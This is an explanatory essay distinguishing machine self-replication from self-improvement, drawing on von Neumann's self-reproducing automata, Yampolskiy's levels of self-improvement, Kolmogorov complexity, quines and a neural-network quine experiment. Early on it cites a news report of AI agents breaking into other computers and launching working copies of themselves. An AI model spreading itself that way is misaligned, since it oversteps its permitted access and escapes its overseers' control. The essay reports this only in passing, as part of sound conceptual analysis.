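# Why machine self-replication is not machine self-improvement

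## What it means for a machine to copy itself and to improve itself

A self-replicating machine makes another machine of the same kind, which can then do the same. A self-improving machine changes itself and afterwards does better on some measure. A machine may have either ability without the other, but people have long discussed the two together. Taylor and Dorin's history *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020) traces the idea of a machine that reproduces to the late 1600s, when philosophers were arguing over René Descartes' view that animals are machines. Within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Samuel Butler and others were writing about machines that might both reproduce and evolve.

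Reporting on artificial intelligence still blurs the two ideas. The Decoder's news report *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes experiments in which AI agents broke into other computers and launched working copies of themselves there. Its headline ends with the words "and they're getting better fast". Both halves of the headline are true, but a reader can easily take them to mean that the agents get better by copying themselves. The agents that did better ran on newer models that companies had built in the meantime, and copying played no part in the improvement.

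### Von Neumann's copying cycle

John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician who also helped design early computers, gave the first rigorous account of how a machine could reproduce. He outlined it in September 1948 in the lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, at a symposium in Pasadena, and went through it again in December 1949 in the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois. The Illinois recording was poor, so his editor, Arthur Burks, reconstructed the text from a faulty typescript and listeners' notes and published it in von Neumann's posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

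Von Neumann pictured a machine afloat in a reservoir, among an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. The machine catches parts, identifies them and joins them. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds from talks that von Neumann gave to friends in June 1948. Four produce, pass on or combine signals. The others are a rigid girder, a part that welds, a part that cuts, and a "muscle" that contracts on a signal. Von Neumann put off the question of fuel and energy. He also warned that nothing remains to explain if a single part already does what a whole organism does, and that if the parts are atoms, the inquiry gets stuck in physics and chemistry before it reaches the question of organisation.

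The machine works from a description, a set of stored instructions for building something. Von Neumann made the description out of the same parts as everything else. It is a chain of girders that serves as a punched tape, where a joint with a side-piece stands for a one and a bare joint stands for a zero. He wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X. Three units of the machine handle this chain.

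- The constructor, A, takes in φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts, using up the chain as it goes. A is a universal constructor: it can build any machine that the stock of parts allows, so long as it has the description.
- The copier, B, takes in a chain and puts out duplicates of it. What the chain describes makes no difference to B.
- The control, C, sets B and A to work in the right order, ties the finished machine to a fresh description and cuts the pair loose.

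Von Neumann proposed building the new machine from a description because the original would be hard to copy directly. Its parts connect in every direction, so a device copying it would struggle to keep track of which ones it had already dealt with. The description is a chain with one beginning and one end, so it is easy to copy.

None of the three units reproduces by itself. Reproduction comes from choosing X to be M, the combination A + B + C, and supplying M with its own description, φ(M). Burks worked out the state of the system after each step and noticed that the outcome depends on how many duplicates B makes.

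| Stage of the cycle | If B makes two duplicates | If B makes three |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M + φ(M) | M + φ(M) |
| B has consumed the description and put out duplicates | M + φ(M) + φ(M) | M + φ(M) + φ(M) + φ(M) |
| A has built a new M, using up one duplicate | M + M + φ(M) | M + M + φ(M) + φ(M) |
| C has tied up the offspring and cut it loose | M, and separately M + φ(M) | M + φ(M), and separately M + φ(M) |

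With two duplicates the parent finishes without a description. It has produced a complete offspring but cannot start another cycle, so the number of machines able to reproduce stays at one however long the process runs. With three, one complete machine becomes two, and the population can double. The Pasadena version avoids the difficulty by a different order of work: A builds first, then B copies the instruction and C inserts the copy into the offspring, while the parent keeps the original. (The letters shift between the lectures as well. In Pasadena D means A + B + C. In Illinois D is any further unit that the machine carries and reproduces along with the rest, in other words a payload, a part that does something other than copying.)

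Importantly, the machine uses one description in two ways. A reads it as instructions, and B copies it as data without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, identifies this double use as the step that avoids an infinite regress. A machine that carried a full description of itself would seem to need a description of that description inside it, and so on without end. In von Neumann's scheme, φ(M) covers only A, B and C. The copier gives the offspring its own φ(M), so φ(M) never has to describe itself. Von Neumann also pointed out that the definition is not circular, because he had specified A, B and C for any X before he let X stand for A + B + C.

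A quine, a program that prints its own source code, uses the same method on a small scale. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match it part by part to von Neumann's machine. The program contains a text template and a few instructions that fill the template with its own text and print the result. It uses the text once as a pattern to follow and once as material to copy. A typical quine does nothing besides print this copy of itself.

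### What counts as a copy

Calling one machine a copy of another requires a standard of likeness. A copy of von Neumann's machine must have the same parts in the same arrangement, and a copy of a computer file must have the same string of characters. Standards can be strict or loose, and people can disagree about which to apply. But none depends on how good the machine is, so a faithful copy of a bad design is still a successful copy.

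The word "self" is harder to apply than the word "copy". Taylor and Dorin concede that no system is truly self-reproducing, since every copy depends on both a structure and a suitable environment. Copying a file takes an operating system, as Zhang and colleagues remark, and von Neumann's machine needs a supply of ready-made parts. *More Recent Developments*, the next chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes how the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse named these surroundings the *Rahmen*, or frame, in 1967. The frame includes everything a replicator draws from outside: raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts, and tools. The more elaborate the frame, the less the machine does itself. Self-replication is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that a system has replicated means little unless we know what its surroundings supplied.

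Von Neumann worried about a different borderline case. A growing crystal reproduces its own pattern, yet nobody wants to call it a self-reproducing machine. One way round this, he suggested, was to require that a self-reproducing system also be able to undergo inheritable mutation. The proposal deals with the crystal, but at a price: it builds the raw material of evolution into the definition of reproduction, and anyone who adopts it will find it harder to ask what reproduction achieves alone. The plainer definition, a system's production of another system of the same kind that can do the same in turn, leaves that question open. (Some researchers mark the difference by keeping "replication" for perfect copies and "reproduction" for copying with variation. Usage conflicts from field to field, and Taylor and Dorin treat the two words as synonyms.)

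Taylor and Dorin distinguish three kinds of self-replicator. A standard-replicator need only build a faithful copy of itself. An evo-replicator, or evolvable self-replicator, can also evolve, which requires heritable variation and selection. Heritable variation means differences between parent and offspring that the offspring passes on, and selection means that some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ. A maker-replicator, or manufacturing self-replicator, produces other goods besides copies of itself. For example, a single maker-replicator might land on an asteroid and multiply before it starts to mine. People who work on maker-replicators usually regard evolution as a danger that the design should prevent, because a machine that evolves may escape its designers' control. Von Neumann wanted his machines both to do useful work and to grow more complex over the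 generations, so Taylor and Dorin class his design as an evo-maker-replicator.

Of the three, only the evo-replicator by definition changes from one generation to the next. A maker-replicator may be very capable, but that capability is in its payload, and its descendants make the same goods until somebody changes the instructions. Taylor and Dorin describe evo-replicators as machines that evolve to become "better adapted, smarter and more complex over time". Selection does tend to make descendants better adapted to their current surroundings, but the claim that they will also be smarter needs separate evidence.

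### What counts as an improvement

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do with given time and resources. The definition fixes time and resources because nearly any system does better with more memory or a faster processor. Von Neumann used the term "complication" for a related idea, which is how involved a machine's purposive operations are, as opposed to how many parts it has. He said he did not know how to measure it.

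An improvement, unlike a copy, always needs a stated measure. Suppose a programmer rewrites a sorting routine so that it runs in half the time but takes up twice the memory. Inspecting the code cannot settle whether speed or memory counts. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, mentions such usual measures as speed, memory use, error rate and closeness to the best possible answer. These work well for a program with one job. But he observes that general-purpose software may gain in one area and lose in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement at all. He suggests an IQ test adapted for machines, but the same difficulty then arises in choosing the test questions. In 1949 von Neumann had similarly thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without saying what surroundings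 it works in and what problems it will meet.

Something must also apply the measure to decide which of several variants counts as better. This evaluator may be an environment, a test, a proof or a person. Design search, which means proposing and testing alternative designs and keeping the better ones, requires an evaluator, but von Neumann's copier works without one.

Yampolskiy sorts self-improving software into three levels, and they give most of the remaining vocabulary.

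At the lowest level, self-modification, a program rewrites its own code without doing anything better. Yampolskiy's examples are programs that scramble their code so that rivals cannot work out how it operates, and viruses that do so to escape detection. In both cases the underlying algorithm stays the same. He reserves the term for changes that bring no improvement, while Zhang and colleagues, who restate his levels, say only that the change need not bring one. Their looser wording is more useful because it makes self-modification the general term for any change a system makes to itself, for better or worse.

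Self-improvement is self-modification that raises capability on a stated measure. Yampolskiy's standard examples are programs that try out many settings of their own parameters and keep those that score best. Returns usually diminish, because the easy gains come first. He illustrates this with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might, for example, make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Each pass makes the compiler faster but does not enable it to find new kinds of improvement, so a program can repeatedly modify itself and still stop improving.

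Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which the gains of each round make the system better at producing the next. Yampolskiy describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". For example, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, not just add more of the kind it already has. He also says that a truly recursive system escapes diminishing returns, so that its improvements grow larger with time. That is a lot to build into a definition, because a system might use each gain to help with the next and still slow down if the problems got harder faster than the system got better. Whether this happens has to be determined case by case. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example. Zhang and colleagues, writing in 2026, place virtually all current language models and agents at the middle level and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top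 one.

Copying is not part of this scale. A system can rise from the lowest level to the highest without ever being copied, and making copies of itself, however many, does not place it on the scale. Yampolskiy notes that after enough rounds of recursive improvement, most of the original code will be gone, and it becomes unclear what "self" refers to. He suggests that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This makes recursive self-improvement look a lot like reproduction, which helps explain why people confuse it with self-replication. Both involve one machine producing another, but replication requires the new machine to resemble its parent, whereas self-improvement requires it to perform better.

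### Four cases, and a virus that changes its looks

Since the two abilities are independent, there are four combinations, and each has a real or easily imagined example.

| | Improves on a stated measure | Does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies itself** | Barricelli's number patterns of 1960 (measure: skill at a board game) | The Morris worm of 1988 |
| **Does not copy itself** | A game-playing program that learns (measure: games won against a fixed opponent) | A pocket calculator |

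A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another across a network. Robert Morris's worm of November 1988 was among the first to spread over the Internet, and according to *More Recent Developments* it caused widespread damage and drew the attention of the mainstream media. As a replicator it was a great success. But what grew that November was the number of infected machines, and the worm had no means of learning from one break-in how to manage the next. (Whether a large number of copies should itself count as a more capable system is a separate question.)

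The learning program improves itself without copying itself. It plays, adjusts the numbers it uses to judge positions, and wins more often against the same opponent, but there is still only one program at the end. The calculator neither copies nor improves itself.

Examples that do both are harder to find, and the best early one is modest. Nils Aall Barricelli, who had run the first computer experiments in artificial evolution at Princeton in 1953, worked with patterns of whole numbers that copied themselves from place to place in a computer's memory. *From Idea to Reality* recounts how, in 1959 and 1960, he made patterns that tried to copy themselves into the same location play a game called Tac Tix for it. Sixteen consecutive numbers in each pattern encoded its strategy. The share of patterns that played with any skill rose in several of the 1960 runs, but the results varied, and in at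 least one run a parasitic pattern appeared and disrupted further progress. Skill at Tac Tix was a fair measure of improvement because it is a different skill from copying numbers. The gain came from contests between patterns that differed, since exact copying only passed on the strategy a pattern already had.

Polymorphic viruses are the self-replicating programs most likely to be mistaken for self-improving ones. A computer virus inserts copies of itself into other programs, and security software finds it by looking for a known stretch of code. A polymorphic virus evades this search by re-encoding itself in each copy so that no two look alike. It therefore replicates and modifies itself at once, which superficially resembles evolution. Yampolskiy mentions such viruses under his lowest level, and Zhang and colleagues give them as its standard example, because every version does the same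 thing by the same method. The virus's author supplied the ability to re-encode, which makes it better at surviving than a virus without that ability. The hundredth copy looks different from the first but is no better at hiding, and a scanner set to recognise one would be just as easily fooled by the other.

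## Why an exact copy is no more capable than its parent

An exact copy has the same parts as its parent in the same arrangement, so it can do what its parent can do and no more. No new ability appears when a machine turns a pool of loose parts into a copy of itself, though it can seem as if one must. We can see why by tracing where everything in the offspring came from.

### The description supplies the complexity

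In his Fifth Lecture at Illinois, von Neumann considered what each unit of his machine contributes. His remarks amount to four premises.

1. The constructor, A, builds a machine X only when it receives φ(X), a complete description of X.
2. The description is as complex as the machine. Von Neumann thought this true "on any reasonable view of what constitutes complexity".
3. The copier, B, turns one description into two, and two copies of a thing are "in no sense of higher order" than the thing itself.
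4. The control, C, only directs the other two units and has no creative ability.

The cycle therefore produces nothing more complex than what went into it. Everything specific to the offspring came from the description, which the parent had from the start.

Von Neumann used copying to answer an argument that machines should get simpler with each generation. A machine that builds another needs a full plan of the product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan, so it seems bound to be the more complex of the two. In a manuscript he started in 1952, von Neumann explained how copying prevents this decline. The copier has a fixed size but can duplicate a description of any length, so a parent can pass on a description as long as its own. Copying therefore lets a line of machines maintain its complexity but does not increase it.

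The 1952 manuscript also shows how much the description has to supply. It replaces the reservoir of parts with an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. The description lists the state of every cell in the rectangle where the new machine will stand, along with a few numbers for the rectangle's size and position, so it leaves no part of the design to the constructor. If the rectangle is 100 cells by 100, the description takes up at least 20,012 cells, about twice as many as the machine itself.

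The argument so far concerns complexity. Extending it to capability requires the premise that two machines with the same parts, arrangement and starting state will do equally well if they have the same surroundings and the same time. The starting state matters because von Neumann's description specifies the new machine as it should be when it is completed. If the parent has learned anything since its own construction, the description does not include it, and the offspring will be less capable than the parent is now. Copying a program's entire memory along with its code avoids this loss, but only makes the copy as capable as the original.

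### Being able to build any machine

In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann explained how a constructor of fixed size could build something larger and more complex than itself. A larger product needs larger instructions, so something of the necessary size and complexity enters the process with them. Likewise, he said, the copier can produce objects bigger than itself, but because it "can only copy", somebody has to feed it an object exactly as big and complex as the product.

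This explains how a small machine can build a big one, but not where the bigger description comes from. None of the three units writes descriptions. A person could write one, or a machine could get one by examining another machine. At Illinois, von Neumann briefly considered a tool that would search over an object, list its parts and connections, and build a duplicate from the list. He later saw a difficulty, which is that probing a working machine may set off its parts and so change the machine being examined. Even without that difficulty, examination gives descriptions only of machines that already exist.

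The constructor could instead work through every possible description in order, and it would eventually build a better machine than itself if the stock of parts allows one. However, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> descriptions of 1,000 bits, or roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros, and most of them describe nothing that works. The constructor would also have no way to recognise the better machine when it had built one.

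Ordinary computers have the same limitation as von Neumann's constructor. He modelled it on Alan Turing's universal automaton, which can imitate any other computing machine once it has a description of that machine. A laptop is, for practical purposes, a universal automaton. It can run the best chess program anyone will ever write for a machine of its size, but it cannot play chess until it has a chess program.

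A toy example from Lu (2026), *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, quantifies what is missing. A teacher has a secret rule for sorting whole numbers. The rule looks at some of the last three binary digits of a number and checks whether an odd number of them are ones. A learner can easily write a program for each of the eight possible rules, but it cannot tell which program to keep until the teacher answers some questions. Asking about the numbers 1, 2 and 4 is enough to identify the rule. If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 instead, two rules remain possible, because the first two answers already determine the third. Lu proves that no method can always identify the rule with fewer than three independent yes-or-no answers. The learner's ability to write all eight programs does not reduce that number, and neither does hearing an answer it could already have worked out.

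### What a closed process can add

Kolmogorov complexity makes the argument about descriptions precise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x as the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

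Now take any system that starts from a fixed state and follows a fixed rule, with no chance involved and nothing coming in from outside. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, give a limit on how complex its later states can be. In slightly simplified notation,

K(state after n steps) ≤ K(rule) + K(starting state) + K(n) + c,

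where c is a constant that does not depend on n. The reason is simple. One way to print the state after n steps is to write a program that contains the rule, the starting state and the number n, and have it run the system for n steps. The shortest program cannot be longer than this one. Only the number n grows as time passes, and writing it down takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits, plus a smaller term to mark where the number ends. A million steps therefore add little more than 20 bits.

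Von Neumann's grid meets these conditions exactly. His reservoir does not quite, because loose parts drift past the machine by chance, but a properly working machine builds the same offspring whatever order the parts arrive in.

Suppose a machine has a description of 1,000 bits that no program can shorten, and it scores 62 out of 100 on some test. It makes an exact copy of itself, both machines make copies, and so on for ten rounds.

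| Doublings | Machines | Bits in all their descriptions together | Bits needed to specify the population | Score of each machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 + c | 62 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 | about 1,001 + c | 62 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,000 | about 1,003 + c | 62 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024,000 | about 1,004 + c | 62 |

Here c covers the rule by which the machines reproduce. The population ends up carrying more than a million bits of description, but anyone who has the first machine and the rule needs only the number 10, which takes four binary digits, to work out all the rest. Those extra bits record how many times the population has doubled. They add nothing to any one machine, and the 1,024th machine scores 62 like the first. (If luck plays a part in the test, the best of 1,024 scores will probably be above the average, but no machine has a better chance than any other.)

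### Skill without new information

A closed system cannot increase its own Kolmogorov complexity by more than a small amount. Some people have argued from this bound that no program can make itself more intelligent without outside help. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* and a later LessWrong post, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, both reject this conclusion, arguing that description length does not measure ability. If they are right, the bound also cannot show by itself that copying adds no ability.

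A commenter on the *Contra Anton* post imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is shorter and predicts better. A program can also get longer without getting better. Yudkowsky gives the example of taking in "a bucket of random bits", which raises Kolmogorov complexity as fast as possible but adds no knowledge.

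The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running, and no program can solve it for all programs. A program that solves it for every program up to some size must be at least about that complex itself. As *Complexity and Intelligence* points out, this limits how much a program of a given complexity can do, but doesn't guarantee that a more complex program will solve more problems. Most solvers fall far below the limit, so a program can improve a great deal without becoming more complex.

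The best real example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules and no human games, and reached superhuman strength. Another commenter on the *Contra Anton* post compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10<sup>20</sup> games. Their Kolmogorov complexity is essentially the same, because the shortest program for either is the same source code with a different number of games filled in. But the second version is far better for anyone who wants a good move now, without waiting for 10<sup>20</sup> games to finish.

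Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to the classical theory's assumption that the length of a computation doesn't matter. With unlimited time, an observer could deduce perfect play from the rules of Go, so a trained network would add nothing. Real observers have limited time, so the network contains a great deal that they could not have deduced from the rules. The researchers propose a measure called epiplexity, roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing resources can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity even when it adds almost nothing to Kolmogorov complexity.

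Lu reaches a compatible result about the problems a machine can solve in principle. No matter how an agent revises itself, even if it rewrites the part that does the revising, it can solve only problems that are computable from the resources it was given. But "computable" here allows any finite amount of time and memory, so these problems include a vast number that the agent cannot yet solve in practice. Lu says explicitly that the result sets no limit on practical improvement.

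Under this bound, a closed system cannot discover facts about the outside world that its rule and starting state do not already determine. If someone tosses a coin in another room, a machine cannot work out how it landed without observing it, and neither can a cleverer successor that it builds. The bound still allows new skill, because a machine with enough computing can get better at using the information it already has.

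Exact copying gives no improvement because it changes nothing inside the machine. Parent and offspring have the same make-up and the same starting state, so they get the same score on any measure under the same conditions, whether or not description length has anything to do with ability. AlphaZero, by contrast, improved because self-play changed the weights in its neural network and the program kept the changes. If each of the 1,024 machines practised for a month after being copied, they might all improve, but so might a single machine that practised for a month and never reproduced.

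Even a system that computation can improve will not benefit from every computation. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses epiplexity to describe what a language model needs to keep improving by learning from data it generates itself. The data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the model's current size and computing budget. A second copy of a description the machine already has is too simple, because the machine can predict every bit of it and so learns nothing from it.

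### Quines, and a network that had two jobs

Quines are the purest case of copying without any other ability. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give one in the programming language Python that takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line is the template, with a gap marked `%r`, and the second fills the gap with the template's own text, in quotation marks, and prints the result. Running the output prints the same two lines again, and the billionth program will do exactly what the first one did. In many languages, an empty program is an even simpler quine, because it prints nothing and so prints itself.

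In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result, now called Kleene's recursion theorem, that explains why quines are always possible. For any computable procedure g(p, y) that takes the text of a program p and an input y, there is a program e whose output on every input y is g(e, y). So e behaves as if it had been given its own text. If g ignores y and returns p, e is a quine. If g counts the characters in p, e reports its own length. If g prints p and then works out a good reply to the chess position y, e is a chess program that also reproduces itself.

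A programmer can therefore give any program the ability to copy itself, usually by adding a few lines. But the theorem provides only the self-reference. Whoever wrote the chess-playing g had to know how to program chess, and adding the self-copying lines does not improve g's play.

In the chess program, the two abilities are in separate lines of code and do not interfere with each other. Chang and Lipson's experiment put both into the same part of a machine. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and they wanted a network that could output its own. A network has far more weights than outputs, so theirs outputs one weight at a time. The input gives the position of a weight, and the output is the network's estimate of that weight's value. The input reaches the rest of the network through a fixed set of random connections,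 which the network does not have to reproduce.

The copying error is the sum of the squared differences between each weight and the network's estimate of it, so a perfect copy scores zero. The version that did nothing but copy had 20,100 weights and started with an error of 90.16. The best of the standard training methods reduced this to 32.10. Alternating ordinary training with a step that replaced all the weights with the network's own estimates reduced it to 0.86 after ten rounds, a root-mean-square average of 0.0065 per weight.

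This method fails if the network repeatedly replaces its weights with its estimates of them without training in between, because the weights quickly shrink towards zero. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every weight, so it copies itself perfectly but, like the empty program, can do nothing else. Chang and Lipson call this network the zero quine.

They also built a network that had to reproduce its own 21,100 weights and recognise handwritten digits. The digits came from MNIST, a standard and fairly easy collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Half of the 100 units in the first layer took in the position of a weight and the other half took in the image. They trained the network to reduce the sum of its copying error and a scaled measure of its mistakes on the digits.

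After 30 passes through the training data, the network classified 90.41 per cent of the test images correctly. An identical network trained only to classify digits reached 96.33 per cent, so adding the copying task raised the error rate from 3.67 to 9.59 per cent. Copying suffered even more, because its error fell in the first few passes but then rose as the network specialised in digits. With longer training, performance on the digits levelled off while the copying error rose sharply. Chang and Lipson conclude that replication takes up a significant part of the network's capacity and that the two tasks conflict.

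The conflict between self-replication and accuracy appeared in one small network on one easy task, and it is not a general law. Anyone can copy the file that holds a neural network without reducing its accuracy, because the operating system does the copying. In the experiment, the same weights had to handle both copying and reading digits, so the two tasks competed. Chang and Lipson hope that self-replication will eventually let artificial intelligence improve continually through natural selection, but the digit experiment involved no selection among copies. The network got better at reading digits because a training procedure compared its answers with the labels on 60,000 images and adjusted its weights.

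## What von Neumann claimed about machines that build more complex machines

Von Neumann knew that reproducing and improving were different, but his Fifth Lecture at Illinois can be quoted both by people who separate the two ideas and by people who conflate them. He observed that living things do something "one degree better than self-reproduction", because organisms have grown more elaborate as they evolved. He also said that machines above a certain size could set off an "explosive" growth of complexity, and his main evidence was a machine that reproduces itself.

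### Factories and organisms

Before describing his machine, von Neumann posed a puzzle about complication, which he also called "the potentiality to do things". He admitted that the notion was "vague, unscientific, and imperfect". He said we can easily talk ourselves into either of two contradictory beliefs about it.

One belief, drawn from factories, is that a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and any builder seems to need the plan of its product as well as the equipment to make it. In a line of machines that build machines, each should therefore be simpler than the one before, until the last can build nothing. Von Neumann called this tendency degenerative.

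The other belief comes from observing organisms, which reproduce and are descended from much simpler ancestors. Von Neumann found it inconceivable that those ancestors contained any description of what came later. A gene can give rise to a human being despite its small size, but he said that it works inside another human being and so may need to carry only "a few cues for a few alternatives". That explanation doesn't extend to evolution, which started from simple entities in lifeless surroundings.

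He also treated the growing complexity of organisms as a separate fact from their abundance. Organisms are such improbable arrangements of matter that it is surprising any exist. Reproduction makes this less surprising, because once a single organism exists by accident in reasonable surroundings, there will soon be many. This explains why organisms are numerous, but not why they became more elaborate.

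Von Neumann thought that people understood too little about organisms to resolve the puzzle by studying them, so he turned to machines, whose parts we know because we put them there. His copying cycle showed that a machine can build another as complex as itself. He also claimed that "the production of a more complicated object from a less complicated object is possible".

Von Neumann's design includes a machine that builds a more complex one. Suppose that the constructor, copier and control (A + B + C) have a million parts between them, and that a payload D has 50,000. Von Neumann gave the machine A + B + C a description of A + B + C + D. It builds a machine of 1,050,000 parts and gives it a copy of the description. The offspring is bigger than its parent and can do whatever D does, which the parent could not. This increase happens only once, because the offspring carries a description of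 itself, so the grandchild and every later machine also have 1,050,000 parts. Someone had put the plan for D on the first machine's tape at the start. The example shows that a machine can build something more complex than itself, but we still don't know how a line of machines could keep growing more complex, as organisms did.

### The threshold and the word "explosive"

Von Neumann reconciled the two beliefs by proposing a minimum number of parts, below which an automaton can build only simpler automata and above which it can build others "of equal or higher complexity". He thought that with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum would be "in the millions", but added that he had no good estimate and that the number would depend on how one defined the parts.

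A little later he stated the idea more strongly, saying that above the critical size, synthesis "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He meant that each automaton will produce others more complex and "of higher potentialities" than itself.

The earlier claim is satisfied if a machine builds its equal, as the self-reproducing machine does. The later claim requires a gain in every generation, and the word "explosive" suggests that the gains compound. We can see the difference by following the descendants of a million-part machine for 50 generations.

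| How each machine compares with its parent | Parts after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent fewer parts | about 5,200 |
| The same number of parts | 1,000,000 |
| One part more | 1,000,050 |
| 10 per cent more parts | about 117 million |

A line of machines that gains one part per generation fits von Neumann's explanation, at least if we measure complexity by counting parts, but that growth is too slow to call an explosion. If a machine with a million parts reproduces itself exactly, its offspring also have a million parts.

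A great deal therefore depends on "if properly arranged", and von Neumann didn't say in the lecture what the arrangement would be. Something would have to supply a new description in each generation, since the copier only duplicates the old one. The new description would have to specify a machine that works and can go on building. Something would also have to make the changes tend to increase complexity, since von Neumann himself said that a random change will most probably be fatal. For the growth to compound, bigger machines would have to make bigger gains, and he gave no argument that they would.

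He also switched between two measures of complication. He defined it by what a machine can do, but he stated the threshold "by the crudest possible standard", the number of parts. Complication by that standard is easy to increase. If we add an idle girder to the description, the offspring will have one more part than its parent and do exactly the same things. If complication means the ability to do difficult things, he needed a way to compare abilities, and he had none.

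Von Neumann said that his claims about complication could not leave "the realm of vague statement" until somebody had defined the term correctly, and that nobody could do so without first studying some critical examples in detail. He pointed out that physicists had discussed the simplest mechanical and thermodynamic systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy. The "explosive" passage is best read as a conjecture whose terms he expected to have to revise.

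### Questions (A) to (E)

Three years later, von Neumann had turned the conjecture into a question. The manuscript he began in the autumn of 1952, which forms Part Two of his book, opens with five questions about automata.

| Question | What it asks | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Logical universality | Which automata can carry out every logical operation that finite means allow? | Already known, from Turing |
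| (B) Constructibility | Can one automaton build another from raw materials, and which ones can it build? | Yes |
| (C) Construction-universality | Can a single automaton build every other? | Yes |
| (D) Self-reproduction | Can an automaton build others exactly like it, and do further tasks as well? | Yes |
| (E) Evolution | Can automata that build automata progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less to more efficient ones? | Yes "to some extent", but the question needs a clearer formulation |

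Von Neumann derived question (D), on self-reproduction, by narrowing (C), and question (E), on evolution, by combining (C) with (D). Self-reproduction is thus one ingredient of evolution, and a positive answer to (D) does not settle (E). He also split (E) into two parts, one about complication and one about efficiency. A machine can become more complicated but less efficient, for example if it gains parts and more elaborate behavior but takes longer to do the same job. He wrote that "efficiency" was the word that most needed clarifying. Without a measure of it, he could not say whether machines would get better.

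Von Neumann planned to answer (A) to (D) rigorously for one model, the grid of 29-state cells. He stopped work some time in 1953 with the design unfinished, and Burks completed it after his death. Von Neumann's discussion of (E) takes up half a page at the end of the first chapter and contains two ideas.

The first is that a machine could rewrite its own description in response to what happens to it, so that its offspring inherit the effects of its experience. Von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding the logical devices for this. Deciding what to write is harder. If a mining machine's drill jams in hard rock, the machine can record the jam, but the jam alone does not determine whether its offspring should have a longer drill, a slower one or no drill at all. Von Neumann called the idea a step in the right direction and said it needed "very considerable additional analyses and elaborations"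 to become really relevant.

His second idea was natural selection. Independent machines in the grid can come into conflict, and biologists believe that conflicts between organisms help drive evolution. He thought the same might happen in his model, under conditions that could be quite complicated but deserved study.

The conflicts von Neumann described earlier are crude, however. A machine in the grid cannot easily move, so conflicts arise mainly when one machine builds where another already stands. He expected this to cause unforeseeable malfunctions and did not suggest that the better machine would survive. In his plan for orderly reproduction, each machine places its offspring by arithmetical rules that keep all the first machine's descendants from colliding. Descendants that follow these rules never compete for space, so selection would need either a machine that breaks them or an unrelated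 family nearby.

### Burks and McMullin on what the problem was

Burks chose the title *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* for von Neumann's book, and justified it by calling the self-reproducing machine the high point of the Illinois lectures. In the preface, he wrote that von Neumann had concentrated on two problems, reliability and self-reproduction, both closely related to complexity. Von Neumann's own outline for the lectures was headed "Theory and Organization of Complicated Automata", and the title of the fifth lecture includes "Problems of Hierarchy and Evolution".

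Barry McMullin reads von Neumann differently in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), which he condensed into a talk of the same name in 2011. In the talk, he says von Neumann's real problem was how machines can build machines more complex than themselves in a general and open-ended way, and he labels machine self-reproduction "Burks' problem".

Part of his case is that self-reproduction alone is too easy. In 1970 Burks imagined a grid of two-state cells in which a cell switches to state one whenever a neighbour is in state one. If we call a single cell a machine, each cell in state one reproduces itself in its neighbours. With four neighbours per cell, and cells that stay switched on, one machine becomes five, then 13, and after 100 steps 20,201. This meets a formal standard for self-replication that Edward Moore proposed in 1962. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution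 in Cellular Automata* (2024) restates the standard as requiring that the number of copies of a pattern eventually reach any given number. Because the grid's rule does the copying, a machine with just one part can build its equal, whereas von Neumann had guessed that this would take millions of parts.

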